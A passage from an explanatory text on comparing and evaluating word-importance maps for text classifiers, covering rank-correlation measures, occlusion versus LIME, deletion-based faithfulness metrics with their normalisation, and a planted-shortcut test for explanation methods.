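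Ties also make pairwise rank agreement depend on the order in which we list the words. The formula checks whether the first word of a pair is more important than the second, and treats a tie as a no. Occlusion and LIME agree on two of the six pairs if we list the four words in text order, but on four if we list them in reverse.

### Results on news texts

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, but not occlusion. For text, they trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to sort sentences from news articles into four topics, and explained its predictions for 7,600 test sentences. They set k to 11, about a quarter of the average sentence length.

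Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The measure is very strict, because a word that is third in one map and fourth in the other counts as a miss. Two random maps of a 44-word text would average about 0.02. Feature agreement reached 0.61 between plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, compared with 0.25 for random maps.

LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.11. Both methods used 500 samples per text, which Krishna and colleagues chose because the scores did not change significantly with more. But 500 is a tenth of LIME's default, so some of the disagreement may come from sampling noise.

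They also tried a softer version of rank agreement, which gives partial credit when a shared word's ranks in the two maps are close. Agreement was higher on this measure, but random orders also score higher on it. If we break ties by text order and include all four words of the running example, the two maps score 0.75, while random orders average 0.69.

The study also surveyed 25 practitioners, about half of them from the original interviews, on what they do when explanations disagree. Fourteen had encountered such disagreements at work. Of those fourteen, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed using another measure, such as fidelity to the model.

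### Rank correlation with ties

Kendall's tau compares two maps one pair of words at a time. A pair is concordant if both maps rank the same word higher, and discordant if they rank the words in opposite orders. The version called tau-b corrects for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, P is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second maps, respectively.

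The running example has six pairs. Occlusion and LIME both put "tight" above "film", so C is 1. They give opposite orders for "tight" and "superb" and for "tight" and "brilliant", so D is 2. Occlusion has three tied pairs and LIME has one, leaving three and five untied. Tau-b is therefore (1 − 2)/√(3 · 5), or −0.26.

Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Tied words share the average of the positions they occupy. Occlusion therefore gives "tight" rank 1 and the other words rank 3, while LIME gives "superb" and "brilliant" rank 1.5, "tight" rank 3 and "film" rank 4. The correlation is −0.27.

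Pearson's correlation skips the ranking and uses the scores:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two maps' scores for word i, and ā and b̄ are the maps' average scores. Multiplying every score in a map by the same positive number does not change r. The table gives all three measures for the examples from earlier sections, with LIME at its default bandwidth and unlimited samples.

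| Text | Tau-b | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb brilliant tight film | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| not bad at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tight and not bad | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The phrase "not bad at all" shows why the correction matters. Both maps tie "not" with "bad" and "at" with "all", and they agree on the other four pairs. Dividing by all six pairs would give 0.67, even though the maps rank the words identically.

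Real networks rarely produce exact ties, so tau-b can change substantially with the order of nearly equal scores. Suppose that deleting "superb" lowered the classifier's score by 0.001, "brilliant" by 0.002 and "film" by 0.003, instead of leaving it unchanged. Tau-b would fall to −0.55. If we swapped the values for "superb" and "film", it would rise to 0.18. These changes are tiny beside the 0.1 for "tight", and Pearson's correlation would stay between −0.18 and −0.15. One remedy is to choose a minimum difference in advance and treat scores closer than this as tied.

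Correlations can also be undefined. In "funny clever funny film", every occlusion score is zero, so all three formulas divide by zero. Software may silently drop such texts from an average. A comparison should report how many such texts there were, because they often contain redundancy that occlusion misses.

The length of the text affects how much a single correlation can show. For random orders of d words without ties, tau has a standard deviation of:

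√(2(2d + 5) / (9d(d − 1)))

For two unrelated rankings, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.17 at 19 words and 0.05 at 179, the average lengths of the film-review sentences and full IMDB reviews that Jain and Wallace used. A tau of 0.3 is therefore within the normal range of chance for a typical sentence but not for a typical review, where even a weak correlation can be significant. In their results, the average tau between attention and leave-one-out was similar on both datasets, but the correlation was significant for only 47% of the sentences, compared with 98% or more of the reviews.

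### The case for Pearson's correlation

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that Pearson's correlation is a better measure of agreement than Kendall's tau. They invent two maps for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. The second gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same small scores in reverse order. Tau between the two maps is −0.43, but Pearson's correlation is 0.99.

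Tau does give too much weight to unimportant words here, but Pearson's correlation of 0.99 depends entirely on "great". Without that word, the correlation for the other six is −1. Similarly, in the third row of the table above, "tight and not bad", Pearson's correlation is 0.95 mainly because both methods give "and" a very low score, even though they disagree about the most important word.

Jukić and colleagues also compared the two measures on real classifiers. Pearson's correlation was consistently higher, which they took as a sign that tau had harshly penalised small differences. However, the two measures have different scales. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, then:

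τ = (2/π) · arcsin(r)

For a recurrent network on film-review sentences, they report a Pearson correlation of 0.54 between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, two gradient-based methods. The formula converts this to a tau of 0.36, close to the 0.35 they report. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the reported tau was usually somewhat lower than the formula predicts, so small differences may explain part of the gap there. A higher number alone is not a reason to prefer Pearson's correlation.

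Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau are both worth reporting. When Pearson's correlation is much higher than tau, the word scores will show whether the methods differ only on unimportant words or also on the most important ones.

### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It finds the share of words that two maps have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and combines these shares:

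RBO = (1 − p) · Σⱼ pʲ⁻¹ · oⱼ / j

Here oⱼ is the number of words in both top-j lists. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the first few positions. If the sum stops after k positions, identical lists score only 1 − pᵏ, which is 0.34 for four words at p = 0.9. Dividing the score by this maximum restores a range from 0 to 1.

With ties broken by text order, the running example has a rank-biased overlap of 0.33 at p = 0.5 and 0.58 at p = 0.9. If "film" ranked second in the occlusion map instead of "superb", the overlap at p = 0.5 would fall by roughly half. Rank-biased overlap therefore needs both a value of p and a rule for ties.

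Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, tested how the choice of similarity measure affects conclusions about LIME's stability. They edited texts without changing the predicted label, and counted an attempt as a success if the similarity between the old and new LIME maps fell below a threshold, which they varied from 30% to 60%. They used 50 texts for each combination of dataset, measure and threshold.

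With the measure they call Kendall's tau, 95% to 100% of attempts succeeded. They consider it useless for this purpose because LIME's own instability was enough to produce the changes. With rank-biased overlap at p = 0.9, only 0% to 28% succeeded. They call this setting coarse but not necessarily bad, and conclude that rank-biased overlap in general offers a good balance.

The result for Kendall's tau needs a correction because the formula used counts the positions where two lists have different words, not discordant pairs, which are pairs of words that the lists rank in opposite orders. The formula is much closer to the rank agreement of Krishna and colleagues. If the last of ten words moves to first place, every word changes position, so rank agreement drops to 0, while Kendall's tau is still 0.6. The experiment is therefore good evidence against comparing exact positions, but provides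 little evidence about Kendall's tau.

### Does agreement show that a map is good?

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance. Their critics call this approach "agreement as evaluation". Its stronger form grades a new explanation by how closely it matches an established one.

They anticipated the objection that unimportant words might add noise and lower every correlation. But the same noise should also have affected the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher on every dataset except SNLI. They also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, and found that the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average. This control is useful because it shows that the test can detect agreement where one would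 expect it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed much of Jain and Wallace's paper but found the correlation experiment convincing. They objected mainly to a different experiment, a search for alternative attention weights that would produce the same prediction.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) later challenged the correlation experiment in *Order in the Court*. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two gradient-based approximations of SHAP with one another and with attention. They explained predictions on 500 texts from each of five datasets, using a recurrent network like the one in the original study and DistilBERT, which belongs to the newer transformer family. The table gives the average tau, leaving out pairs where one method is built on the other.

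| Classifier | Among the established methods | Between these methods and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

For DistilBERT, attention agreed with the established methods slightly better than they agreed with one another, so rejecting attention for its low correlations would mean rejecting the other methods too. Sampling noise cannot explain all of the low correlations. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't use random samples, yet their average tau on film-review sentences was only 0.05 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.87 for the recurrent network.

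But the first row of the table supports Jain and Wallace, who drew firm conclusions only about recurrent networks. In those networks, the other methods agreed with one another much more than they did with attention. The criticism is stronger for transformers, where the established methods do not agree well enough to serve as a standard.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, also argues that maps that look alike can have a low rank correlation. For one sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average tau was 0.01. This is mainly an objection to rank correlation, and measuring feature agreement on the top few words might avoid it.

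Their other argument is that there may be no single ideal ranking for a new map to match. Jukić and colleagues write instead that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The four-word example contradicts this, because occlusion and LIME rank its words differently and each map is correct for what it measures.

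High agreement between two maps is also weak evidence that they are correct. On film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had an average tau of 0.97 for the recurrent network, but Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, so they would share many errors. Occlusion and LIME could also agree because both give the classifier texts with words removed or masked.

Agreement also depends on the classifier's training. Jukić and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the network's internal representation of each word close to the word's original vector. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, this raised the average tau between methods from 0.52 to 0.65 for a recurrent network. The penalty may have made the network easier to explain, but the higher agreement does not show that the maps became more faithful.

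The 2022 paper recommends asking people whether explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, these human judgments measure plausibility. The 2021 version recommended diagnostic tests of the methods themselves, which is better advice for anyone interested in faithfulness.

Researchers still evaluate maps by their agreement with other maps. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) treats leave-one-out scores as the ground truth for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a network's output back through its layers, and scores each map by its Pearson correlation with leave-one-out. By this standard, LIME would score −0.17 on the running example, and any other map that credited "superb" and "brilliant" for the prediction would also score badly.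 A low score would show that a map does not predict the effects of deleting single words, but not necessarily that the map is wrong.

Comparing a new map with baselines is most informative when several methods that work differently agree with one another and the new map disagrees with all of them. Even then, the disagreement is only a reason to investigate further.

### Comparing occlusion and LIME directly

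The figures above do not measure how well occlusion and LIME agree on real classifiers. Jain and Wallace tested leave-one-out but not LIME. Krishna et al. and Neely et al. tested LIME but not occlusion, and Jukić et al. left out LIME because it would have taken too much computation.

We also can't infer how well two methods agree from each one's correlation with gradients. Two maps that each have a Pearson correlation of 0.6 with a third can have any correlation from −0.28 to 1 with each other. Figures from one classifier may not hold for another. Jukić and colleagues report a tau of 0.35 for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on film-review sentences, where Neely and colleagues found 0.87 with a similar recurrent network.

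It is therefore better to measure the agreement on the classifier in question and compare it with the agreement between LIME runs with different random seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a similar baseline for attention, training eight models that differed only in their random seeds to find out how much attention weights normally vary. Rerunning LIME takes less computation than training new models and keeps the classifier fixed, so any variation comes from the explanation method.

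In the running example, "superb" and "brilliant" are equally likely to come first in a LIME run, so two runs with 5,000 samples have the same top word only half the time. The tau between two runs is either 1 or 0.67 and averages 0.83. Occlusion's tau-b with a single run is −0.24, slightly different from the earlier figure because a single run breaks LIME's tie between the two words. The disagreement between the methods is much larger than LIME's sampling noise.

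With Pearson's correlation, the average agreement between LIME runs underestimates the highest agreement an occlusion map could reach with a single run. Both LIME runs contain noise, while occlusion of a deterministic classifier contains none. If two runs have a correlation of 0.64, each has a correlation of about √0.64, or 0.8, with the map LIME would produce from unlimited samples. An occlusion map perfectly correlated with that noise-free map would therefore have a correlation of about 0.8 with a single run.

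For a set of texts, we can run LIME ten times on each, compare every pair of runs, and then compare occlusion with each run. Shuffling the words in one map gives the agreement expected by chance for texts of the same length. The average can hide large differences between texts, so the spread is worth reporting too. If occlusion agrees with LIME about as well as LIME agrees with itself, we have found no difference between the methods beyond sampling noise. If agreement is much lower, we can check the words that consistently change rank for interactions, starting with the pair test described earlier.

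## Scoring faithfulness by deleting words

Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree, but not which describes the classifier better. The most common tests of faithfulness are deletion tests, which remove a map's top-ranked words, or keep only those words, and record the classifier's new score.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, proposed two such measures. They start from a rationale r, which is a set of words or passages offered as the reason for a prediction:

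comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f is the score of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness means the score falls a long way when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, and a value near zero means the rationale alone almost reproduces the original score. DeYoung and colleagues offered both metrics as simple first attempts and said that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, later described the two as by far the most widely used metrics of their kind.

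A saliency map ranks all the words instead of selecting a few, so someone has to decide how many top words to delete. The usual solution is to try several values of k and average the results. With every value from 1 to d, the average comprehensiveness is:

AOPC = (1/d) · Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without the top k words)]

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. The curve plots the classifier's score against the number of deleted words, and AOPC is the average gap between the curve and the original score. Average sufficiency is calculated the same way, but using the score for the top k words alone instead of the score for x without the top k words.

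The ranking should use signed scores, because deleting a word that counts against the class raises the score and so lowers the map's comprehensiveness.

### Flips and single deletions

Other metrics are based on the predicted label. The top-word flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes when we delete the single highest-ranked word. Another metric is the number of words we have to delete, in ranked order, before the label changes, divided by the length of the text. Lower values are better, and a text whose label never changes gets the worst value, 1.

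The deletion rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the map's score for each word and the fall in the classifier's score when that word alone is deleted. Huang and colleagues applied all five metrics to ChatGPT, but its confidence values were too coarse to show the effect of many small deletions.

### Scores for the four-word example

In our example, LIME ranks "superb" and "brilliant" first, then "tight", then "film". Occlusion ranks "tight" first and ties the other three words. The table shows the results for each k, averaged over random orders of the tied words.

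| k | Fall without top k: LIME | Fall without top k: occlusion | Shortfall with only top k: LIME | Shortfall with only top k: occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.233 |

Under LIME's ranking, the first deletion removes either "superb" or "brilliant" and has no effect, because one of them is enough. The second deletion removes the other, and the score drops to 0.2. Under occlusion's ranking, the first deletion removes "tight" and lowers the score by 0.1. At least one of "superb" and "brilliant" then remains until the third deletion, and often until the fourth.

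The next table adds the other metrics, along with the average result for a random ranking.

| Metric | LIME | Occlusion | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.575 | 0.333 | 0.354 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.233 | 0.154 |
| Top-word flip rate (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of words deleted before a flip (lower is better) | 50% | 92% | 83% |
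| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | −0.27 | 1 | 0 |

Occlusion does worse than a random ranking on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the share of words deleted before the prediction flips. It ranks "tight" first, which delays the deletion of the two words that support the prediction. Yet its deletion rank correlation is perfect, while LIME's is −0.27, which is worse than chance. LIME's score equals the Spearman correlation between the two maps in the previous section because single-deletion effects are occlusion scores.

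Which method scores higher also depends on k. Occlusion has the higher comprehensiveness when only the top word is deleted (0.1 against 0 for LIME), but LIME scores higher when the top two words are deleted (0.7 against 0.1).

The way the software breaks ties can also change the score considerably. Occlusion's comprehensiveness rises to 0.45 if ties follow text order and falls to 0.275 if they follow the reverse order. Published formulas also differ in which values of k they include. Zhou and Shah start at k = 0, which changes LIME's comprehensiveness to 0.46 and its sufficiency to 0.20. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compute sufficiency by deleting words from the lowest-ranked up until none remain. This counts the empty text but not the full one, and gives LIME 0.25. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

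### How the metric can decide the winner

Zhou and Shah found a similar pattern in a real network. They explained a RoBERTa classifier's predictions on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences average 19 words, and removed words by deleting them. The "search" column shows a ranking they found by optimising the metrics directly.

| Metric | LIME | Occlusion | Search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
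| Comprehensiveness | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.740 | 0.218 |
| Sufficiency | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.212 |
| Top-word flip rate | 25.5% | 26.4% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Share of words deleted before a flip | 28.1% | 40.6% | 25.2% | 72.3% |
| Deletion rank correlation | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.438 | 0.004 |

LIME does better than occlusion when the metric deletes or keeps several words, and occlusion does better when the metric deletes only one. Occlusion easily beats a random ranking on every row, unlike in the four-word example, so total redundancy like that of "superb or brilliant" is probably not typical of these sentences.

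Occlusion's two wins follow from the definitions. Its scores are the single-deletion effects, so their rank correlation with those effects is always 1. It also ranks the word with the largest effect first. With two classes, if there is any single word whose deletion would flip the label, deleting the top-ranked word will flip it. This can fail with three or more classes. Deleting the top-ranked word might lower the predicted class's probability from 0.50 to 0.40 without changing the label, while deleting another word lowers it only to 0.42 but raises another class to 0.50.

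Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if we can search for the map that scores best on it. All of the metrics above depend only on the classifier, the text and the map, so all of them are solvable. A text of 19 words has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, which is too many to try, so Zhou and Shah used a beam search, which builds a ranking from the top, one word at a time. At each step it makes new rankings by adding each remaining word to each partial ranking it has kept, then keeps only the best results, up to a fixed number called the beam size. They used a beam size of 100 and maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

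The running example shows why it helps to combine the two metrics. Suppose the search keeps only one partial ranking. If it uses comprehensiveness alone, it starts with "tight", the only word whose deletion lowers the score, and ends with a comprehensiveness of 0.45. If it subtracts sufficiency, "tight" gets 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 at the first step and "superb" gets 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The search then starts with "superb" (or "brilliant", which ties with it) and finds LIME's ranking, which has a comprehensiveness of 0.575.

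On the real classifier, the search with a beam size of 100 took 4.37 seconds per text and LIME took 4.75. With a beam size of 1, the search took 0.38 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717, above LIME's 0.682. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has no reason to prefer LIME.

By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it, and the search might exploit the classifier's odd reactions to particular fragments of text. Zhou and Shah tested this in two ways. First, they scored the searched rankings on metrics that the search had not used. These rankings needed the fewest deletions to flip the prediction, and their top-word flip rate was close to the maximum. Second, they added random noise to the rankings, because a ranking built on flukes should lose its advantage when a few words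 change places. The searched rankings deteriorated slightly faster than the others on comprehensiveness but stayed ahead even when many words had swapped. This is reasonable evidence against severe overfitting, but all of these metrics involve deleting words from the same classifier's inputs, so they may share weaknesses.

One metric in the study, the insertion rank correlation, measures how steadily the classifier's score rises as words are added back to an empty text, from least to most important. A random ranking did best, with 0.599, against 0.396 for occlusion and 0.342 for LIME. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a fundamental flaw in the metric. A good ranking probably leaves the score almost flat until the last few words return, and small fluctuations along the flat part lower the correlation. Without the random ranking for comparison, a reader might have taken occlusion's lead over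 LIME as evidence that occlusion is more faithful.

### Circular test or definition of importance?

These tests are arguably circular. Deletion rank correlation measures agreement with an occlusion map, so occlusion would score a perfect 1 even on a classifier with random weights, and that score is not evidence that occlusion is a good explanation method. Zhou and Shah point out that any explanation method can be turned into a metric this way. For example, if we scored maps by their distance from LIME's map, LIME would come first.

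The alternative is to treat a metric as a definition of importance. Which words to delete to lower the score fastest is a clear question about a classifier, and comprehensiveness measures how well a ranking answers it. A map that does best on the metric is then the right answer to that question. The same is true of the deletion rank correlation if we want to know the effect of deleting each word alone.

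This defence works only for someone who wants to know what the metric measures. It does not justify calling the higher-scoring method "more faithful" in general, and it gives no reason to prefer one such measurement over another. Comparing occlusion with LIME is therefore of limited interest, because both summarise the effects of deleting words and the result depends largely on how many words the metric deletes. The metrics are more informative about a map from another source, such as a language model's written list of important words, because nothing in how the model produces the list guarantees that deleting those words will lower the classifier's score.

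Solvability is also useful in practice because the searched ranking shows how much room for improvement there is. A random ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.218, and the searched ranking has 0.740. LIME covers 89% of that distance and occlusion 56%. The searched ranking can't fully replace the baselines because it only puts the words in order and doesn't show how much more one word matters than another.

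Zhou and Shah prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation. This avoids the circularity but measures usefulness rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that an explanation can help people without being faithful.

### Occlusion and LIME on three datasets

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods more broadly in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They used e-SNLI (pairs of sentences), long film reviews and tweets. For each dataset, they trained five classifiers with each of three architectures: a transformer (BERT), a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM.

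To measure faithfulness, they masked the top 10% of the tokens in every text, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recomputed the classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, at each step. They report the area under the curve of these scores. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes performance drop sharply early on. (The paper's formula describes the area under the loss of performance, for which higher would be better, but in the reported results lower is better.) The table shows the mean area over the five classifiers, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

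| Architecture | Dataset | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | e-SNLI | 48.1 ± 10.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 |
| Transformer | Film reviews | 59.0 ± 13.7 | 69.0 ± 6.2 |
| Transformer | Tweets | 42.2 ± 7.9 | 52.2 ± 4.3 |
| CNN | e-SNLI | 56.2 ± 1.7 | 54.3 ± 0.9 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 59.1 ± 8.5 | 59.9 ± 7.8 |
| CNN | Tweets | 65.8 ± 1.6 | 61.2 ± 1.5 |
| LSTM | e-SNLI | 51.9 ± 7.7 | 54.7 ± 3.1 |
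| LSTM | Film reviews | 44.4 ± 3.0 | 45.0 ± 3.8 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 55.0 ± 3.2 | 48.7 ± 2.3 |

LIME has the lower area in six of the nine rows, including all three for the transformer. But the gap is larger than both standard deviations in only four rows, and occlusion has the lower area in three of those, so the results do not show that either method is generally more faithful. LIME's standard deviations for the transformer are also large, so its result depended heavily on which of the five trained networks it explained.

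The comparison with random rankings is more worrying. A random ranking scored 56.1 on e-SNLI, 49.3 on the film reviews and 56.5 on the tweets. On the film reviews, LIME and occlusion both did worse than random by about 10 points or more for the transformer and the CNN. The reviews average 835 tokens, so removing a single token may barely change the output, giving occlusion little basis for ranking tokens. The comparison is only approximate, however, because Atanasova and colleagues give one random score per dataset, and a random ranking would presumably score differently on each architecture.

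Gradient methods did much better. The best scored 37.1 for the transformer on e-SNLI and 31.6 for the CNN. A new explanation may therefore beat occlusion and LIME on this test and still be much worse than one computed with access to the network.

In this paper's main results table, LIME scores far higher than occlusion for the transformer on e-SNLI, at 0.809 against 0.523. These numbers average several properties, including agreement with human annotations, so they are not faithfulness scores.

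### Why scores from different classifiers are not comparable

Researchers also use deletion metrics to compare classifiers, for example to argue that a training method makes a model easier to explain. They apply the same explanation method to two models and call the one with the better score more interpretable. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and they argue that these studies' conclusions may be wrong.

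They illustrate this with two linear models of four features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when all features are present. Because the models are linear, the weights are a perfect explanation. But their comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one feature.

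Interactions have a similar effect. For "superb brilliant tight film", the best possible ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.575 and the worst has 0.225. For "not bad at all", where the classifier needs both "not" and "bad", the best is 0.8 and the worst is 0.4. A score of 0.575 is therefore the highest possible for the first text but slightly below the middle of the range for the second.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between the limits for that classifier and text:

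normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For "superb brilliant tight film", LIME's normalised comprehensiveness is 1 and occlusion's is 0.31. In the linear-model example, the perfect explanation would score 1 for both.

The limits also vary a lot between real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second.

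Finding the exact limits is practical only for short texts. Edin and colleagues tried every possible ranking of the words in texts of up to 12 words. They didn't need to, because the best and worst rankings can be worked out from the classifier's score for each subset of words, and a 12-word text has only 4,096 subsets, compared with 479 million rankings. For longer texts they used Zhou and Shah's beam search, which took about a minute for 100 words with BERT on an A100 graphics processor.

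A beam size of 5 was enough on most datasets, but AG-News, a dataset of news articles, needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that the classifier's output changed only when several words were deleted together. The running example supports this explanation. With a beam size of 1, the search for the highest comprehensiveness starts with "tight" and stops at 0.45, which would give LIME a normalised score of 1.56. Scores above 1 should be impossible, so they indicate that the beam is too narrow.

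Normalisation often changed which classifier scored higher. On AG-News, Kendall's tau between the raw and normalised rankings of the classifiers was only 0.25 for comprehensiveness. The rankings of explanation methods within a single classifier changed less, with tau between 0.81 and 0.99 across the five datasets. Edin and colleagues therefore consider normalisation unnecessary when comparing methods on one classifier.

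That advice is reasonable, but normalisation can change which method scores higher on average. For a single text, rescaling can't change which map scores higher. Over many texts, it gives more weight to those where the best and worst rankings are close together. If occlusion and LIME have similar averages, it helps to check that their order is the same with and without normalisation.

### What damaged texts do to the scores

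Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show in *Robust Infidelity* how differently two similar classifiers can respond to missing words. They ranked tokens with Integrated Gradients and replaced them one by one with a placeholder until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens they had to replace, so a higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful explanation.

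| Dataset | F1: BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT / RoBERTa | Texts that never flipped: BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9% / 86% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88% / 94% |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14% |

The two classifiers of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa, are almost equally accurate at detecting toxic language, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. This is mainly because deleting words never changed RoBERTa's label for 86% of the texts. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's behaviour is therefore arguably better, even though its score is lower.

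If deleting words never flips the prediction for a text, even a perfect map would get the worst possible result. Normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because when no deletion has much effect, the highest and lowest possible scores are nearly equal and the formula divides by a number close to zero. A comparison of maps should report how many texts never flip under any of the rankings, since those texts can't be used to tell which map is better.

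Even when a map seems to find the right words, the score may not keep falling as they are replaced. In one example from Crothers and colleagues, a positive review contains "The beautiful images and solemn words". Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the positive score from over 99% to 71.7%, but replacing two more words, which left only "words", raised it to 94.8%. The last two replacements lower the map's comprehensiveness, although their effect mostly reflects how the classifier reacts to a row of placeholders. The internal representations of the film-review sentences had already moved well away from those of normal sentences after two replacements.

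Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still accept these metrics for comparing explanations of the same classifier, where the classifier's odd reactions to missing words are common to every map's test. But those reactions may not affect every map's score equally. Pham and colleagues found, with occlusion and input marginalization, that a method can gain an advantage when the test removes words the same way the method does. Running the test with both deletion and masking shows whether the top-ranked method depends on how words are removed.

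Comparisons of raw scores across models continue. El Kacemi and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyped associations. They ranked tokens with SHAP, kept only the top few and masked the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, but sufficiency became worse in all five training runs:

| Share of tokens kept | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
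|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

They conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful. The change in sufficiency is consistent and also appeared with rankings from Integrated Gradients, but the raw scores are not enough to establish its cause. The penalty may have changed the range of scores that any ranking could achieve, a problem that normalisation addresses.

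The scores within each column are also odd. If the top tokens carried the evidence for the prediction, keeping ten times as many should bring the output closer to the original, but sufficiency stayed the same for the ordinary model and got worse for the other. At least 90% of each document was masked in every case, so the scores may mainly reflect how each model responds to an almost empty document. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have distorted the results. This could easily be tested by feeding both models a fully masked document. If its score differs from the original prediction by about as much as the sufficiency values above, those values have little to do with which tokens SHAP selected.

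## Testing maps where the right answer is known

Deletion metrics let us compare maps without knowing which words the classifier relied on. We can instead set up a case where we know those words in advance, for example by training the classifier to follow a rule we chose. We then count a map as right if it ranks those words first.

### Planting a rule in the training data

Classifiers sometimes learn shortcuts, which are rules that predict the label in the training data but that we would not expect to hold elsewhere. For example, BERT sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB can learn to largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant a shortcut on purpose and test whether explanation methods find it:

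1. Choose a rule based on tokens that never occur in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, regardless of its original label. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Give both classifiers new texts with planted tokens. The first should get nearly all of them right, and the second should do no better than chance.
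5. Compute maps for these texts and check how highly they rank the planted tokens.

The fourth step establishes the right answer. If the second classifier does no better than chance, the other words do not predict the planted label, so the first classifier must be using the planted tokens. In the experiments, classifiers of the first kind scored at least 99.7% and those of the second kind scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

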